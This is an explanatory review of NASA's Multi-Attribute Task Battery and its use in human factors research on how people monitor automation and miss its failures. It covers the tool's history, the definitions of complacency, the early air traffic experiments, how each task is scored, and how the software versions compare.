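# The Multi-Attribute Task Battery as a Testbed for Research on Monitoring Automation

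## What the battery is for and where it came from

The Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) is a computer program from NASA that gives one person four flight-like tasks at the same time. The participant sits at a screen with a keyboard and a joystick. The upper left corner shows two lights and four gauges, and the participant presses a key when one of them leaves its normal state. A target drifts in the upper middle, and the participant steers it back to the center with the joystick. Radio messages come over headphones, and the participant changes the frequency when a message begins with their call sign. The lower right shows fuel tanks, two of which drain constantly, and the participant keeps them at the right level by switching pumps on and off. Software can take over some of this work, in which case the participant only watches that part of the screen and steps in if something goes wrong.

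Researchers on automation use the battery mainly to study that last arrangement, which they call supervisory control, in which a person oversees an automated process and intervenes when it fails. Pilots do this when the autopilot is on, as do air traffic controllers whose computers look for conflicts between aircraft. It can be hard because a failed system may look exactly like a working one. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, described a case from the Miami air traffic control center. Radar data processing failed for five minutes one afternoon in May. The safety features that should have alerted controllers to the fault, including the "display frozen" indication, also failed, and the controllers' screens continued to look normal.

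To study such moments in a laboratory, an experimenter writes a script of malfunctions. For example, the pointer on the second gauge might shift upward three minutes into the session. That abnormal reading is the malfunction, and it occurs whether or not any automation is running. If the automation catches it, the gauge returns to normal and the participant has nothing to do. If the automation misses it, the event is an automation failure, and only the participant can correct it. If a script contains 20 malfunctions and the automation catches 15, the automation is 75% reliable and the participant faces five automation failures. The participant's monitoring should be judged on those five, because a score out of 20 would mix the participant's performance with the automation's.

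The experimenter also sets the task load, which is the demands placed on the person: how many tasks run at once, how often events occur, and how hard the target is to control. Workload is the effort a person puts into meeting those demands, and it can differ even when the task load is the same. Two people can work through an identical script and report very different effort, or one of them can keep effort low by letting the fuel levels drift. In *Crew Workload Strategies in Advanced Cockpits*, Hart argued that people manage their time and effort, aiming for acceptable results at a workload they can tolerate, contrary to the assumption behind a good deal of earlier measurement that they passively turn demands into performance. A researcher who doubles the rate of events therefore doubles one part of the task load, but still has to find out how workload changed.

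### Complacency, from incident code to working definition

The concern that people stop watching automation closely is older than the battery. In 1976 NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which let pilots, controllers and others confidentially report hazards they had seen. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Billings and colleagues, who ran it, already saw growing automation in the air and on the ground as a source of human problems whose seriousness "may not be fully understood."

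The people who classified these incidents used complacency as one of their labels for what had gone wrong. According to *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the coding definition described a self-satisfaction that can lead to a loss of vigilance and that rests on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. This definition is adequate for sorting reports after the event but much less useful for prediction, because an analyst who knows that a pilot missed a warning can nearly always infer an unjustified assumption.

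In the title of a 1981 paper for a corporate aviation safety seminar in Denver, human factors researcher Earl Wiener asked whether complacency was a useful term for air safety. He described complacency as a psychological state with a low index of suspicion. Thackray and Touchstone (1982), in *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists*, wrote of a feeling of well-being or security that a smooth and reliable system produces in its operator. Other writers have used the word for overconfidence, contentment and loss of situation awareness. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, lists these uses along with critics' complaint that such a loose concept lets an investigator see complacency everywhere.

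All of these definitions treat complacency as a mental state. The working definition that Parasuraman and Manzey drew from the literature relies mostly on what can be observed. Under this definition, complacency occurs when a person monitoring an automated system monitors it less than some standard requires and performs worse as a result, usually by missing a failure or responding late. An operator who rarely glances at the gauges but catches every failure does not meet the definition, because performance has not suffered. Nor does one who checks the gauges as often as anyone could ask and still misses a failure. Applying the definition therefore requires evidence of where the operator's attention went and how that affected performance, but many experiments have collected only the second. The definition also does not specify which standard to use, and researchers still disagree about which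 is right.

### An air traffic experiment that found little

Before the battery existed, the most direct laboratory attempts to produce complacency came from the Federal Aviation Administration's Civil Aeromedical Institute. The agency was planning a control system in which computers would find conflicts between aircraft while controllers increasingly just watched. In a 1982 study, Thackray and Touchstone had 16 experienced controllers monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. Half corrected altitude deviations themselves. The other half signaled each deviation and waited to see whether the computer would correct it, which it always did. The second group took somewhat longer to notice deviations, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that controllers' training may protect them from complacency, or that the comparison condition was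 already so passive that automation could hardly make it more so.

Seven years later, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tried again with a better design in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*. They tested 40 university students with no air traffic experience, 20 with a computer aid and 20 without. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths on the display, each with a small block of text that gave its altitude and speed. The harder task was to notice when two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which meant constantly comparing numbers. The aid flagged such pairs but missed two in two hours, one about midway through the first half-hour and one near the end. Both groups also had to spot three Xs in place of an altitude reading, a simpler event that the aid did not flag.

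The aided students found 35 of 40 conflicts on the two pairs that the computer missed, and the unaided students found 36 of 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to rely on the computer and do worse than the unaided ones on these pairs, increasingly so as the session went on, but they did not.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts found, of the 40 that the aid missed | 35 | 36 |
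| Mean time to find the early one | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Mean time to find the late one | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

At the first automation failure, however, the aided students took twice as long as the unaided students. The difference was statistically significant, though the spread of times suggests that a few very slow people produced much of it. By the last failure the gap had nearly gone, mainly because two hours of comparing altitudes had tired the unaided students and slowed them down. The aided students were about as slow at the end as they had been at the start. Automation therefore slowed students early on without causing more misses, and fatigue in the unaided group later hid this effect.

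The experiment also could not have ruled out a moderate effect on misses. Every miss in either group came in the last half-hour, so the relevant comparison is 15 of 20 people against 16 of 20. A rough 95% interval around that five-point difference runs from about 31 points worse with the aid to about 21 points better. The evidence on attention is also weaker than it looks. Thackray and Touchstone used the time to spot the three Xs as an index of general scanning, and the groups did not differ on it. But the Xs were obvious to anyone who looked at them, so a student could have kept scanning the screen after he or she had stopped comparing altitudes.

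Thackray and Touchstone attributed the result to motivation. They had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and these students rated their effort and attentiveness about as high as the others did. Another possible explanation is the set-up. Everything the students had to watch was on one radar display, and they had no other task, so an aided student could keep checking the computer's work without neglecting anything else. Pilots seldom can, because they monitor automation while they fly, talk and manage fuel. Checking a system that is nearly always right takes time from work that will certainly suffer without it.

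To test that idea, researchers needed a task in which monitoring competed with other work. Participants needed something demanding to do by hand, which the experimenter could add or remove without changing the malfunctions. Each task needed its own score, because a person who neglects the gauges may be doing very well at something else. Automation failures also had to occur more often than twice in two hours, or the results would again depend on a handful of events. Thackray and Touchstone themselves looked to lengthy field studies or highly realistic simulation with prototype equipment, but most researchers took up a much cheaper method.

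### The battery's origin at Langley

The MATB came out of research on a question related to automation monitoring. Ruth Arnegard, a doctoral student at Old Dominion University in Norfolk, Virginia, wanted to measure strategy, meaning how people with several things to do decide what to do when. Most existing laboratory tasks left too little room for choice. Arnegard (1991), in *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload*, credits all the software to Raymond Comstock of NASA's Langley Research Center in nearby Hampton, where Arnegard held an internship. NASA paid for the work under grant NGT-504-05, and the call sign that participants listen for in the original battery, NGT504, matches the grant number.

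The program's forerunners include Window/PANES (1989), a simulation of flying tasks for research on workload and performance, and SCORE (1988), a task battery for analyzing strategic behavior. The new battery is also meant for studying strategy, which is clearest in two features. The fuel task has many workable solutions, so participants can differ in how they approach it. A scheduling window shows when the tracking and radio tasks will need attention, up to eight minutes ahead, so that participants can plan.

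In the main experiment, 24 students completed four 64-minute sessions over two days, and each session included four levels of workload. Performance improved with practice and fell as workload rose. Many students also developed a strategy for the fuel task that helped them cope better with the busiest periods, but Arnegard reported that the same strategy was associated with "errors of complacency." The dissertation also discusses overconfidence in automation. From its first use, the battery produced the kind of behavior that Thackray and Touchstone had looked for, though Arnegard had not designed the experiment to isolate it.

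Comstock and Arnegard (1992) made the program available to others in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*. The report is a manual containing the wording of the instructions to participants, sample data files and listings of the program code. Both the report and the program's header carry Langley's name and address, but some later accounts place the battery's origin at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The confusion may have arisen because Ames contributed the NASA Task Load Index, the six-part questionnaire on which participants rate their workload.

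Comstock and Arnegard describe the battery as a benchmark set of tasks for laboratory studies of performance and workload, similar to what aircrew do in flight but under close experimental control. They don't mention complacency in that description. The instructions tell participants that the research concerns human performance at different levels of "busyness." Automation was an option from early on, and version 4.0, from September 1991, extended it to the fuel task. The manual lists script commands that switch tracking and fuel management between manual and automatic control, but no separate command that does this for the system monitoring task, the lights and gauges, which is the one complacency researchers would usually want to automate.

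The manual also lists "freedom to use non-pilot test subjects" among the battery's advantages. The tasks require no knowledge of aerodynamics or flight procedures. The experimenter introduces them one at a time, lets the participant practice each, asks whether he or she has used a mouse or joystick before, and explains how a mouse works to anyone who has not. This made the battery practical for university laboratories, which can recruit students in large numbers more easily than pilots. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives some support to using non-pilots, because it found complacency in both naive and expert participants when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. That finding leaves open whether students and professionals show complacency to the same degree.

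In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used the battery to study complacency. They automated the system monitoring task, had participants do the tracking and fuel management tasks by hand, and found the poor monitoring that the earlier work in Oklahoma City had not. Their experiment became the model for many later ones. A Google Scholar search in April 2018 returned 681 publications that refer to the battery, 86 of them from the 1990s, 231 from the 2000s and more than 360 from 2010 onward. The count includes works that only mention the battery, so the number of experiments run on it is smaller.

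## How the four tasks work and how they are scored

The most reliable guide to the tasks is the original program's code, which Comstock and Arnegard printed in their manual. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software* (Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011) documents a later NASA version with the same four tasks and some different defaults. Experimenters can change most of the numbers below, so two studies that both used the MATB may have given participants quite different tasks.

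| Default setting | Original MATB | MATB-II |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed to correct a gauge | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time allowed to correct a light | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Time allowed to answer a radio message | no limit | 30 seconds |
| Participant's call sign | NGT504 | NASA504 |
| Measurements of tracking error | 10 per second | 20 per second |
| Target level in each main fuel tank | 2,500 units | 2,500 units |
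| Fuel that each main tank loses | 800 units per minute | 800 units per minute |

For research on monitoring, the most important difference between the original MATB and MATB-II is the time-out on the gauges. A participant who takes 12 seconds to notice a bad gauge gets credit for it in the original but a miss in MATB-II. According to Santiago-Espada and colleagues, MATB-II accepts time-outs between 10 and 60 seconds and substitutes 30 seconds for anything outside that range, so an experimenter who enters 5 seconds to set a stricter limit gets 30 seconds, which makes the task easier.

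### System monitoring

In the system monitoring task, the green light is normally on, and the participant presses F5 if it goes out. The red light is normally off, and the participant presses F6 if it comes on. Each gauge is a vertical scale with a pointer that drifts up and down around the middle. In a malfunction, the pointer drifts around a higher or lower point instead, and the participant presses the key shown under that gauge (F1 to F4), whichever way the pointer has shifted.

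A shifted pointer can be hard to spot in the original program because its range overlaps with the normal one. The pointer normally swings about 8 pixels either side of its center, and a malfunction moves the center by only 11 pixels. For more than a third of the time, a shifted pointer is therefore somewhere a normal one could also be. A participant who looks at the gauge then could reasonably conclude that it is fine, and would have to keep watching to be sure, since the pointers take about 3.5 to 8 seconds to complete a cycle. MATB-II moves the pointer into a separate region at the top or bottom of the scale, which should make a single glance more informative.

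When the participant presses the right key, the pointer jumps to the center and stays still for 1.5 seconds, and a yellow bar lights up below it. If the participant does nothing, the gauge returns to normal at the time-out, without a message or sound to signal the miss. Anyone who looks a moment later sees four normal gauges.

The experimenter decides when each malfunction happens, which light or gauge it affects, and how long the participant has to respond (the time-out). In the original program, a malfunction scripted for a gauge that is already out of range has no effect and does not appear in the data file. An experimenter who counts malfunctions from the script will score a miss for an event that never happened. Experimenters can avoid this problem by spacing malfunctions on the same gauge further apart than the time-out.

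The original program has six preset levels of automation for the whole battery but no command for automating this task alone. At the highest level, it stops presenting malfunctions, which leaves the participant with nothing to supervise. Complacency researchers therefore had to modify the program so that software caught some malfunctions and missed others.

The main score is the detection rate:

detection rate = 100 × (automation failures corrected before the time-out ÷ automation failures presented)

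When the participant does the task by hand, every malfunction counts in the denominator. Response time is measured from the start of the malfunction to the correct key press. A false alarm is a key press for a light or gauge that is working normally.

Averaging response times straight from the data files can be misleading, because the original program records a miss as a negative time (about −20 seconds for a gauge) and a false alarm as zero. Suppose a participant corrects nine gauges in 4 seconds each and misses the tenth. The mean for the corrected gauges is 4 seconds, but averaging the whole column gives (36 − 20) ÷ 10, or 1.6 seconds, which looks plausible for an alert participant. MATB-II also records misses as negative numbers.

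Detection rate and response time can also rank participants differently when both are calculated correctly. Suppose Ana corrects five of ten automation failures in an average of 3 seconds, and Ben corrects nine in an average of 7 seconds. Ana's average is lower only because it leaves out the five failures she missed, which would have been her slowest. If each miss counts as 20 seconds, the least it could have been, Ana's mean rises to 11.5 seconds and Ben's to 8.3. A study that reports response times without detection rates can therefore rank its participants or conditions in the wrong order.

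False alarms matter because a participant can get a perfect detection rate without looking at the screen. In the original MATB, pressing all four gauge keys every 19 seconds, or about 13 key presses a minute, would correct every gauge malfunction. Few participants are likely to do this deliberately, but some may press a key on suspicion when they are too busy to check. False alarms are usually reported as a count per block rather than a percentage, because the script doesn't mark the occasions when a participant rightly did nothing. Pressing the wrong key can also produce both a false alarm and a miss. If gauge 2 fails and the participant presses F3, the program logs a false alarm on gauge 3 and leaves gauge 2 out of range, which becomes a miss unless the participant notices and tries again.

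### Tracking

In the tracking task, the participant has to keep a circular target inside a small rectangle at the center of a grid. Engineers call this compensatory tracking, meaning that the screen shows how far the target is from where it should be but not what is pushing it. There are no separate events to detect. The only changes the experimenter scripts are switches between manual and automatic control and changes in difficulty.

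Some descriptions of the battery say that a sum of sine waves pushes the target. The code of the original program is simpler than that, with one sine wave for sideways movement and one for vertical movement. At medium difficulty, with t in seconds and distances in pixels, they are approximately:

sideways push = 110 × sin(2πt ÷ 21)

vertical push = 45 × sin(2πt ÷ 28)

The sideways wave repeats every 21 seconds and the vertical one every 28, so the combined pattern repeats every 84 seconds. Most people would probably take it for random drift, though a participant who tracks for an hour has many chances to learn it. Everyone faces the same push, but the target's path also depends on how the participant moves the joystick. High difficulty shortens the two cycles to about 16 and 21 seconds, and low difficulty lengthens them to about 63 and 84. The size of the push stays the same, so the difficulty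 setting controls only how quickly the participant has to react.

The joystick's position sets how fast the correction builds up. Holding the stick to the left keeps moving the target to the left until the participant brings the stick back to the middle. The experimenter can set the stick's sensitivity from 1 to 48, and 34 is typical for a joystick.

Under automatic control, the participant has nothing to do on this task. The software moves the target back to the center in small steps, then adds slight random movements so the display does not look frozen. The original program cannot make this automation fail, but the experimenter can switch it off, with or without an "AUTO END" message beforehand. The push restarts from zero each time the task switches to manual control, so the target starts near the center.

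The usual score is the root-mean-square (RMS) error. The program measures how far the target is from the center many times a second, squares each distance, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMS tracking error = √[ Σ(xᵢ² + yᵢ²) ÷ N ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the horizontal and vertical distances at measurement i, and N is the number of measurements. The original program multiplies vertical distances by 1.37 to put them on the same scale as horizontal ones. One 15-second interval in Comstock and Arnegard's sample data has 150 measurements, and the squared distances add up to 51,279. Dividing the sum by 150 gives 341.9, and the square root of that is 18.5 pixels.

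With the default push, someone who never touches the joystick would score about 89 pixels over a full pattern, at any of the three difficulty levels. Interval scores in the sample data run from about 12 to 54, so even the worst is well below that level. A participant who scores near 89 for several minutes has probably stopped tracking.

Researchers who want one score for a whole block should add up the squared distances and the number of measurements across all the intervals, then calculate the RMS error once. Averaging the interval scores usually gives a lower answer. For example, the interval after the one above has an RMS error of 39.6. The average of the two scores is 29.0, but the RMS error for the full 30 seconds is 30.9. Scores in pixels also depend on the screen and the size of the tracking window, so a score of 30 may not represent the same performance in two laboratories.

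An alternative score is the percentage of time that the target spends inside the rectangle, which extends 40 pixels to each side of the center in the original program. Suppose Ana keeps the target 10 pixels from the center for 54 seconds and then lets it stray to 100 pixels for 6 seconds, while Ben holds it 33 pixels to the right for the whole minute. Both have an RMS error of 33 pixels, but Ben kept the target inside the rectangle the whole time and Ana only 90% of it. Squaring gives large errors a lot of weight, so a short lapse can produce the same RMS error as a steady, moderate error. The lapse is probably more interesting for a study of attention, and a plot of error over time will show it.

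### Communications

The communications task is in the lower left of the screen, which shows the participant's call sign, two navigation radios (NAV1 and NAV2) and two communication radios (COM1 and COM2). Each message gives a call sign twice and then an instruction, such as to set NAV1 to 109.7. In the original MATB, the participant selects the radio with the up and down arrow keys, changes its frequency in steps of 0.2 MHz with the left and right arrow keys, and presses Enter. MATB-II uses on-screen buttons and scroll bars instead.

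Messages for other aircraft serve as distractors. The original MATB has 20 messages for the participant and 20 for other aircraft, whose call signs are NLS217, NRK362, NAL478 and NDL183. These all start with N, like the participant's call sign, NGT504, so the participant has to listen at least as far as the second letter. The distractors in MATB-II include airline names such as "Citris 211", which are easier to tell apart from the participant's "NASA 504".

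The experimenter sets the number and timing of both kinds of message. Neither NASA version has software that answers the radio for the participant. At the higher automation levels of the original program, the messages stop. A researcher who wants participants to supervise an automated radio would have to build the automation.

Accuracy can mean choosing the right radio, or choosing the right radio and also setting the right frequency. In Comstock and Arnegard's sample data, the participant responded to three messages. If the messages played in the order in which the manual lists them, the participant chose the right radio every time but set the right frequency only once, scoring 100% for radios and 33% for complete answers. The other two settings were off by 0.2 MHz, one key press too few in one case and one too many in the other. Both scores are worth reporting because they help distinguish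 someone who hears every message but miscounts key presses from someone who does not hear the messages. MATB-II records the two scores separately. The original program records only what the participant did, so the researcher has to compare the responses with the list of messages.

Distractors, which are messages meant for other aircraft, can distort the overall percentage. When the participant ignores one, MATB-II marks both the radio and the frequency as correct. This is reasonable for a single message, but if half of the messages are distractors, a participant who never responds will score 50%. The researcher should calculate accuracy only on messages addressed to the participant's aircraft and count responses to distractors separately.

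Response times on this task depend on much more than attention. In MATB-II, timing starts when the recording starts, and the instruction can take up to 10 seconds to finish, which leaves about 20 of the 30 seconds for carrying it out. The number of key presses also varies with how far the new frequency is from the old one. In the first sample response, the participant pressed the first key 8.7 seconds after the message started, changed the frequency six times and pressed Enter at 11.3 seconds. The time to the first key press is therefore a better measure of how quickly a participant notices the message than the time to Enter, though it still includes most of the listening.

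### Resource management

The resource management task shows a diagram of six fuel tanks joined by eight pumps. Tanks A and B are the main tanks. Each holds up to 4,000 units and loses 800 a minute, and the participant tries to keep both at 2,500 units. Tanks C and D are supply tanks that hold up to 2,000 units and start with about 1,000. Tanks E and F never run out. The participant switches a pump on or off with the number keys, and each pump moves fuel in one direction at a fixed rate.

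| Pump | Moves fuel from | To | Units per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | 800 |
| 2 | E | A | 600 |
| 3 | D | B | 800 |
| 4 | F | B | 600 |
| 5 | E | C | 600 |
| 6 | F | D | 600 |
| 7 | A | B | 400 |
| 8 | B | A | 400 |

The events in this task are pump failures. A failed pump turns red and stops, and the participant cannot restart it until a scripted repair occurs. After the repair, the pump is off, even if it was running before it failed. Pumps also switch off automatically when the tank they draw from is empty or the tank they fill is full, and they stay off until the participant turns them on again. The experimenter sets the failures, the repairs, the pump rates and the rate at which the main tanks lose fuel.

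When software runs the task in the original program, it checks the fuel levels every two seconds and switches pumps at fixed thresholds. For example, it turns pump 2 on when the level in tank A falls below 2,480 and off when it rises above 2,550. The word "AUTO" appears under the main tanks and the numbers disappear, but colored bars still show the levels. When control returns to the participant, the pumps stay as the software left them.

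At these flow rates, the participant cannot set the pumps once and leave them. The tolerance band for tank A runs from 2,000 to 3,000 units. With no pumps running, the tank loses 800 units a minute and falls from 2,500 to the bottom of the band in 37.5 seconds. Pump 2 is the obvious one to turn on because its source never runs out, but it adds only 600 units a minute. The level still falls by 200 a minute and, from 2,500, leaves the band after 2.5 minutes. If the participant also runs pump 1, the tank gains 600 units a minute and rises from 2,500 to 3,000 in 50 seconds.

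One solution is to leave pump 2 on and run pump 1 a quarter of the time. Pump 1 then adds an average of 200 units a minute, which equals the shortfall. For example, if the participant runs pump 1 for 15 seconds of every minute, the level rises by 150 units and then falls by 150 over the other 45 seconds.

This plan takes 200 units a minute out of tank C, which would empty it in about five minutes. Pump 5 refills the tank and has to run a third of the time to keep its level steady. If a participant turns pump 5 on and forgets about it, tank C fills after about 2.5 minutes and the pump shuts off. The tank then holds 2,000 units, enough for another ten minutes, so in a 10-minute block this participant would do no worse than one who managed pump 5 carefully.

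The effect of a pump failure depends heavily on which pump fails. The sample script in Comstock and Arnegard's manual has pump 1 fail for 59 seconds. Under the plan above, tank A loses about 200 units in that time and stays inside the band if it started near 2,500, so the participant can safely ignore the failure. If pump 2 fails for 59 seconds and the participant changes nothing, the tank loses 600 units a minute, leaves the band after 50 seconds and ends at about 1,910.

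| Pumps supplying tank A | Change per minute | Time from 2,500 to the edge of the band |
|---|---|---|
| None | −800 | 37.5 seconds |
| Pump 2 | −200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Pump 2, and pump 1 a quarter of the time | 0 on average | stays inside |
| Pump 1 a quarter of the time (pump 2 has failed) | −600 | 50 seconds |
| Pump 1 all the time | 0 | stays inside until tank C is empty |

When pump 2 fails, the remedy is to run pump 1 continuously, which adds the 800 units a minute that tank A loses. This empties tank C quickly. Starting from 1,000 units, tank C lasts 75 seconds with pump 5 off and five minutes with it on. If the participant filled tank C to 2,000 units beforehand and keeps pump 5 on, it lasts ten minutes. The participant also has to notice when pump 2 is repaired, because it comes back switched off. If the participant goes back to running pump 1 a quarter of the time without restarting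 pump 2, tank A starts falling by 600 units a minute again, with no red light to indicate the cause.

Researchers mostly use one of two scores. The percentage of time within 500 units of the target counts any level between 2,000 and 3,000 as equally good. The RMS fuel error counts every departure from 2,500 and gives large ones extra weight:

RMS fuel error = √[ Σ(Lᵢ − 2,500)² ÷ N ]

Here Lᵢ is the fuel level at measurement i. The researcher calculates the error for each main tank and can then average the two.

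These scores can rank participants in opposite orders. Suppose Ana keeps both tanks at 2,950 for a 10-minute block, while Ben keeps them at 2,500 for nine minutes and at 1,500 for one. Ana is inside the band 100% of the time with an RMS error of 450 units, and Ben is inside it 90% of the time with an RMS error of 316. Ana may have kept a reserve in case a pump failed, which is sensible if the instructions present the whole band as acceptable. The original instructions call the band acceptable but add that performance is best at 2,500, so participants can reasonably read them either way. Researchers should make the instructions match the score they choose.

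Both NASA versions also record the fuel levels at uneven intervals, every 30 seconds by default and again whenever the participant switches a pump. Averaging all the records gives too much weight to periods when the participant was busy with the fuel task, when the levels may well have been worst. Using just the 30-second records fixes this but leaves only 20 measurements in a 10-minute block. A better method is to calculate the levels between records, which is easy because they change at a constant rate until a pump starts or stops.

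### The scheduling window

The scheduling window, in the upper right of the screen, marks upcoming periods of manual tracking and radio work with thick bars and the rest of the time with thin lines. Participants do not respond to it, and it is not scored. It does not show upcoming malfunctions or pump failures, so it cannot directly help participants catch an automation failure, though it can help them decide to fill tank C before manual tracking begins.

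In the original program, the script controls the communications bars separately from the messages, and the two may not match. Messages can arrive during a period that the window shows as quiet, so it helps to watch a full run of the script before testing anyone.

### How long each task can wait

Tracking needs continuous attention. At medium difficulty, the push can carry a centered target out of the rectangle in about 1.2 seconds if the participant doesn't move the joystick. It takes longer at some points in the cycle, but the participant never has time for a long look at something else.

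System monitoring needs intermittent attention. To be sure of catching every shift, a participant has to check each gauge at least once per time-out, or every 20 seconds in the original MATB and every 10 in MATB-II. Some checks take a few seconds because the positions of normal and shifted pointers overlap. Nothing on the rest of the screen indicates when a check is due.

The communications task requires auditory attention. Participants can listen while looking at the target or the gauges, but each message plays only once, and carrying out the instruction takes their eyes and at least one hand off the other tasks.

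The resource management task mostly requires planning. A participant who has set the pumps well can leave the tanks alone for a minute or two, and most of the skill is in deciding when to check them again and how to prepare for a pump failure.

Tracking and system monitoring conflict the most because both require visual attention. Participants who look away from the target see the circle slide out of the rectangle almost at once, but they get no sign that they have missed a malfunction on the gauges, because it disappears by itself.

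## Choosing a version of the software

The original MATB needs Microsoft QuickBASIC 4.5, which modern computers cannot run without an emulator, so a new study will usually use a version built by another group. The main versions have the same four tasks and a similar screen layout, but their automation behaves quite differently. For a study of missed automation failures, the practical options are AF-MATB and OpenMATB.

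| Version | Maker | Language | Source code | How researchers script events | Data files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MATB | NASA, 1992 | QuickBASIC | Published | Text file, written by hand | One per task |
| MATB-II | NASA, 2011 | C++ | Closed | XML file, written by hand | An event log and one file per task |
| AF-MATB | US Air Force, 2010 and 2014 | MATLAB | Closed | Point-and-click generator | Logs and a performance summary |
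| OpenMATB | University researchers in France, 2020 | Python | Open, free software license | Text file, written by hand | One log for all tasks |
| USAARL MATB | US Army, 2024 | MATLAB | Closed, program on request | Point-and-click generator | Raw data and calculated scores |

Comstock and Arnegard printed the original code, so other researchers could adapt it. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first adaptation appeared in 1992 and left out the radio task.

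NASA did not release the source code of MATB-II. The catalog page for NASA's *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)* lists tests on Windows XP, Vista and 7, so a laboratory with newer computers has to try the program first. Tracking is the only task that MATB-II can automate, but the same page describes the component tasks as automated or manual, which could mislead someone planning a complacency study. The program also has training and testing modes that add menus and text boxes to the screen. In training mode, these show how fast the main fuel tanks are draining, so an experimenter who leaves that mode on gives participants information that the standard display lacks.

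The US Air Force released AF-MATB in 2010. *An Updated Version of the U.S. Air Force Multi-Attribute Task Battery (AF-MATB)* (Miller, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) documents a much-extended second release. It runs on Windows 7 or later and requires Microsoft Office. It also requires a runtime for MATLAB, a commercial programming environment, but the package includes that runtime. The researcher enters the number of events for each task, and the generator schedules them. Pressing the Escape key twice resets the program and erases the data from the interrupted trial, so it is safer to disable the key before testing anyone.

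Cegarra, Valéry and colleagues (2020) released *OpenMATB* as open-source software, so anyone can read the code, change it and share the result. The first release used Python 2.7. Version 1.2 requires Python 3.9, runs on Windows, Mac and Linux, and can automate every task. It also checks scripts for invalid values, logs performance measures, and can stream data to physiological recording software. Another copy of the *OpenMATB* repository links to a Windows program that does not require installing Python, but it is version 1.1. Researchers should check the project's own repository for later releases before starting a study and use the same version throughout.

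The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) developed its version from TSU-MATB, a 2017 program from Tennessee State University. Version 2.2, described by Vogl and colleagues, runs without a MATLAB license, and the laboratory supplies it on request. Its generator shows where each event falls in the session. Another laboratory can recreate the same events from the settings and a seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. TSU-MATB was meant to have public source code, but Vogl and colleagues list the source as unavailable in their comparison of versions. Verdière (2018) offers *MATB*, a separate MATLAB adaptation of MATB-II.

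### Automation that misses chosen malfunctions

A complacency study needs automation that corrects some malfunctions and misses others at times the experimenter chooses. The versions differ most in their support for this.

| Version | Tasks that software can take over | Can automated system monitoring miss chosen malfunctions? |
|---|---|---|
| Original MATB | Tracking, resource management | No, without changing the program |
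| MATB-II | Tracking | No |
| AF-MATB (2014) | System monitoring, tracking, resource management | Yes |
| OpenMATB 1.2 | All four | Only if the script switches the automation off and on |
| USAARL MATB 2.2 | All four | No, lower reliability only slows it down |

Miller and colleagues modeled AF-MATB's automated system monitoring on a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman. When the automation detects a bad gauge, the red light comes on and the gauge returns to normal within a few seconds. When it misses one, the light stays off and the participant has to press the key for that gauge. The light is also off when all the gauges are normal, so participants cannot discover a miss by watching the light alone. Pressing the key for a bad gauge that the automation has already detected counts as a false alarm.

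AF-MATB can also make the fuel automation fail, so that one of the main tanks drifts out of range and the participant has to press a reset button. In one example in the manual, tank A drops from 2,481 to 2,281 liters in four seconds, and the participant then has ten seconds to respond. The level recovers along the same curve whether or not the participant responds, so researchers should score the reset presses rather than the fuel level. Vogl and colleagues list AF-MATB as able to automate all four tasks, but Miller and colleagues describe automatic modes for all but the radio task.

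OpenMATB can turn the automation of each task on or off but has no setting for its reliability, which Vogl and colleagues count as a limitation. A script can get around this by turning the automation on and off at any moment. For example, if the time-out is 10 seconds and the automation should miss a malfunction at 2:00, the script can turn the automation off at 1:59 and on again at 2:11. If it turned the automation on at 2:05, the software might correct the gauge then, leaving the participant only 5 seconds to respond. Malfunctions that the automation is supposed to catch can't be scheduled between 1:59 and 2:11.

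OpenMATB has a text label for the automation mode of the system monitoring task. If the label changes on screen when the script turns the automation off, it warns the participant just before each failure, and the study no longer measures monitoring. A pilot session would show whether this happens.

In USAARL MATB, the experimenter can set a reliability from 0 to 100, but the number has a different meaning. For system monitoring, it determines how long the software waits before it responds:

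waiting time = time-out × (1 − reliability ÷ 100)

With a time-out of 10 seconds, USAARL MATB corrects every malfunction after 2.5 seconds at a reliability of 75 and after 5 seconds at a reliability of 50. The participant therefore experiences slow automation but never an automation failure, so these percentages are not comparable to the reliability figures in most complacency research. The software seems better suited to its makers' other interests, such as automation that takes over a task when the participant's performance drops below a threshold.

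### Displays, feedback and controls

The tracking window in the original MATB is wider than it is tall. Stretching it to fill the same part of a modern widescreen monitor would exaggerate the difference, and participants might steer differently from side to side than up and down. MATB-II uses a square window. The first release of OpenMATB allowed either shape, but version 1.2 allows only a square because unequal proportions could distort the scores. This makes new studies easier to compare with one another, but researchers who want the original's rectangle have to change the code.

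The target's movement also differs between versions. The original moves it in a fixed pattern, AF-MATB lets the experimenter set ranges for its speed and the time between changes of direction, and USAARL MATB makes it drift randomly. OpenMATB has followed the original's method since version 1.2, which implies that studies with earlier releases used a somewhat different path. These differences are another reason not to compare tracking errors across versions.

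The gauges also vary between versions. In AF-MATB, a malfunction moves the pointer further in the direction it is already going, so a script sets the time of a malfunction but not its direction. USAARL MATB has four lights instead of gauges, and any light that comes on needs a response. A light that changes color is probably easier to notice in peripheral vision than a small shift in a pointer, so detection rates from this version should not be compared directly with those from gauge studies. USAARL MATB also has a fuel target of 2,000 units, while the other versions use 2,500.

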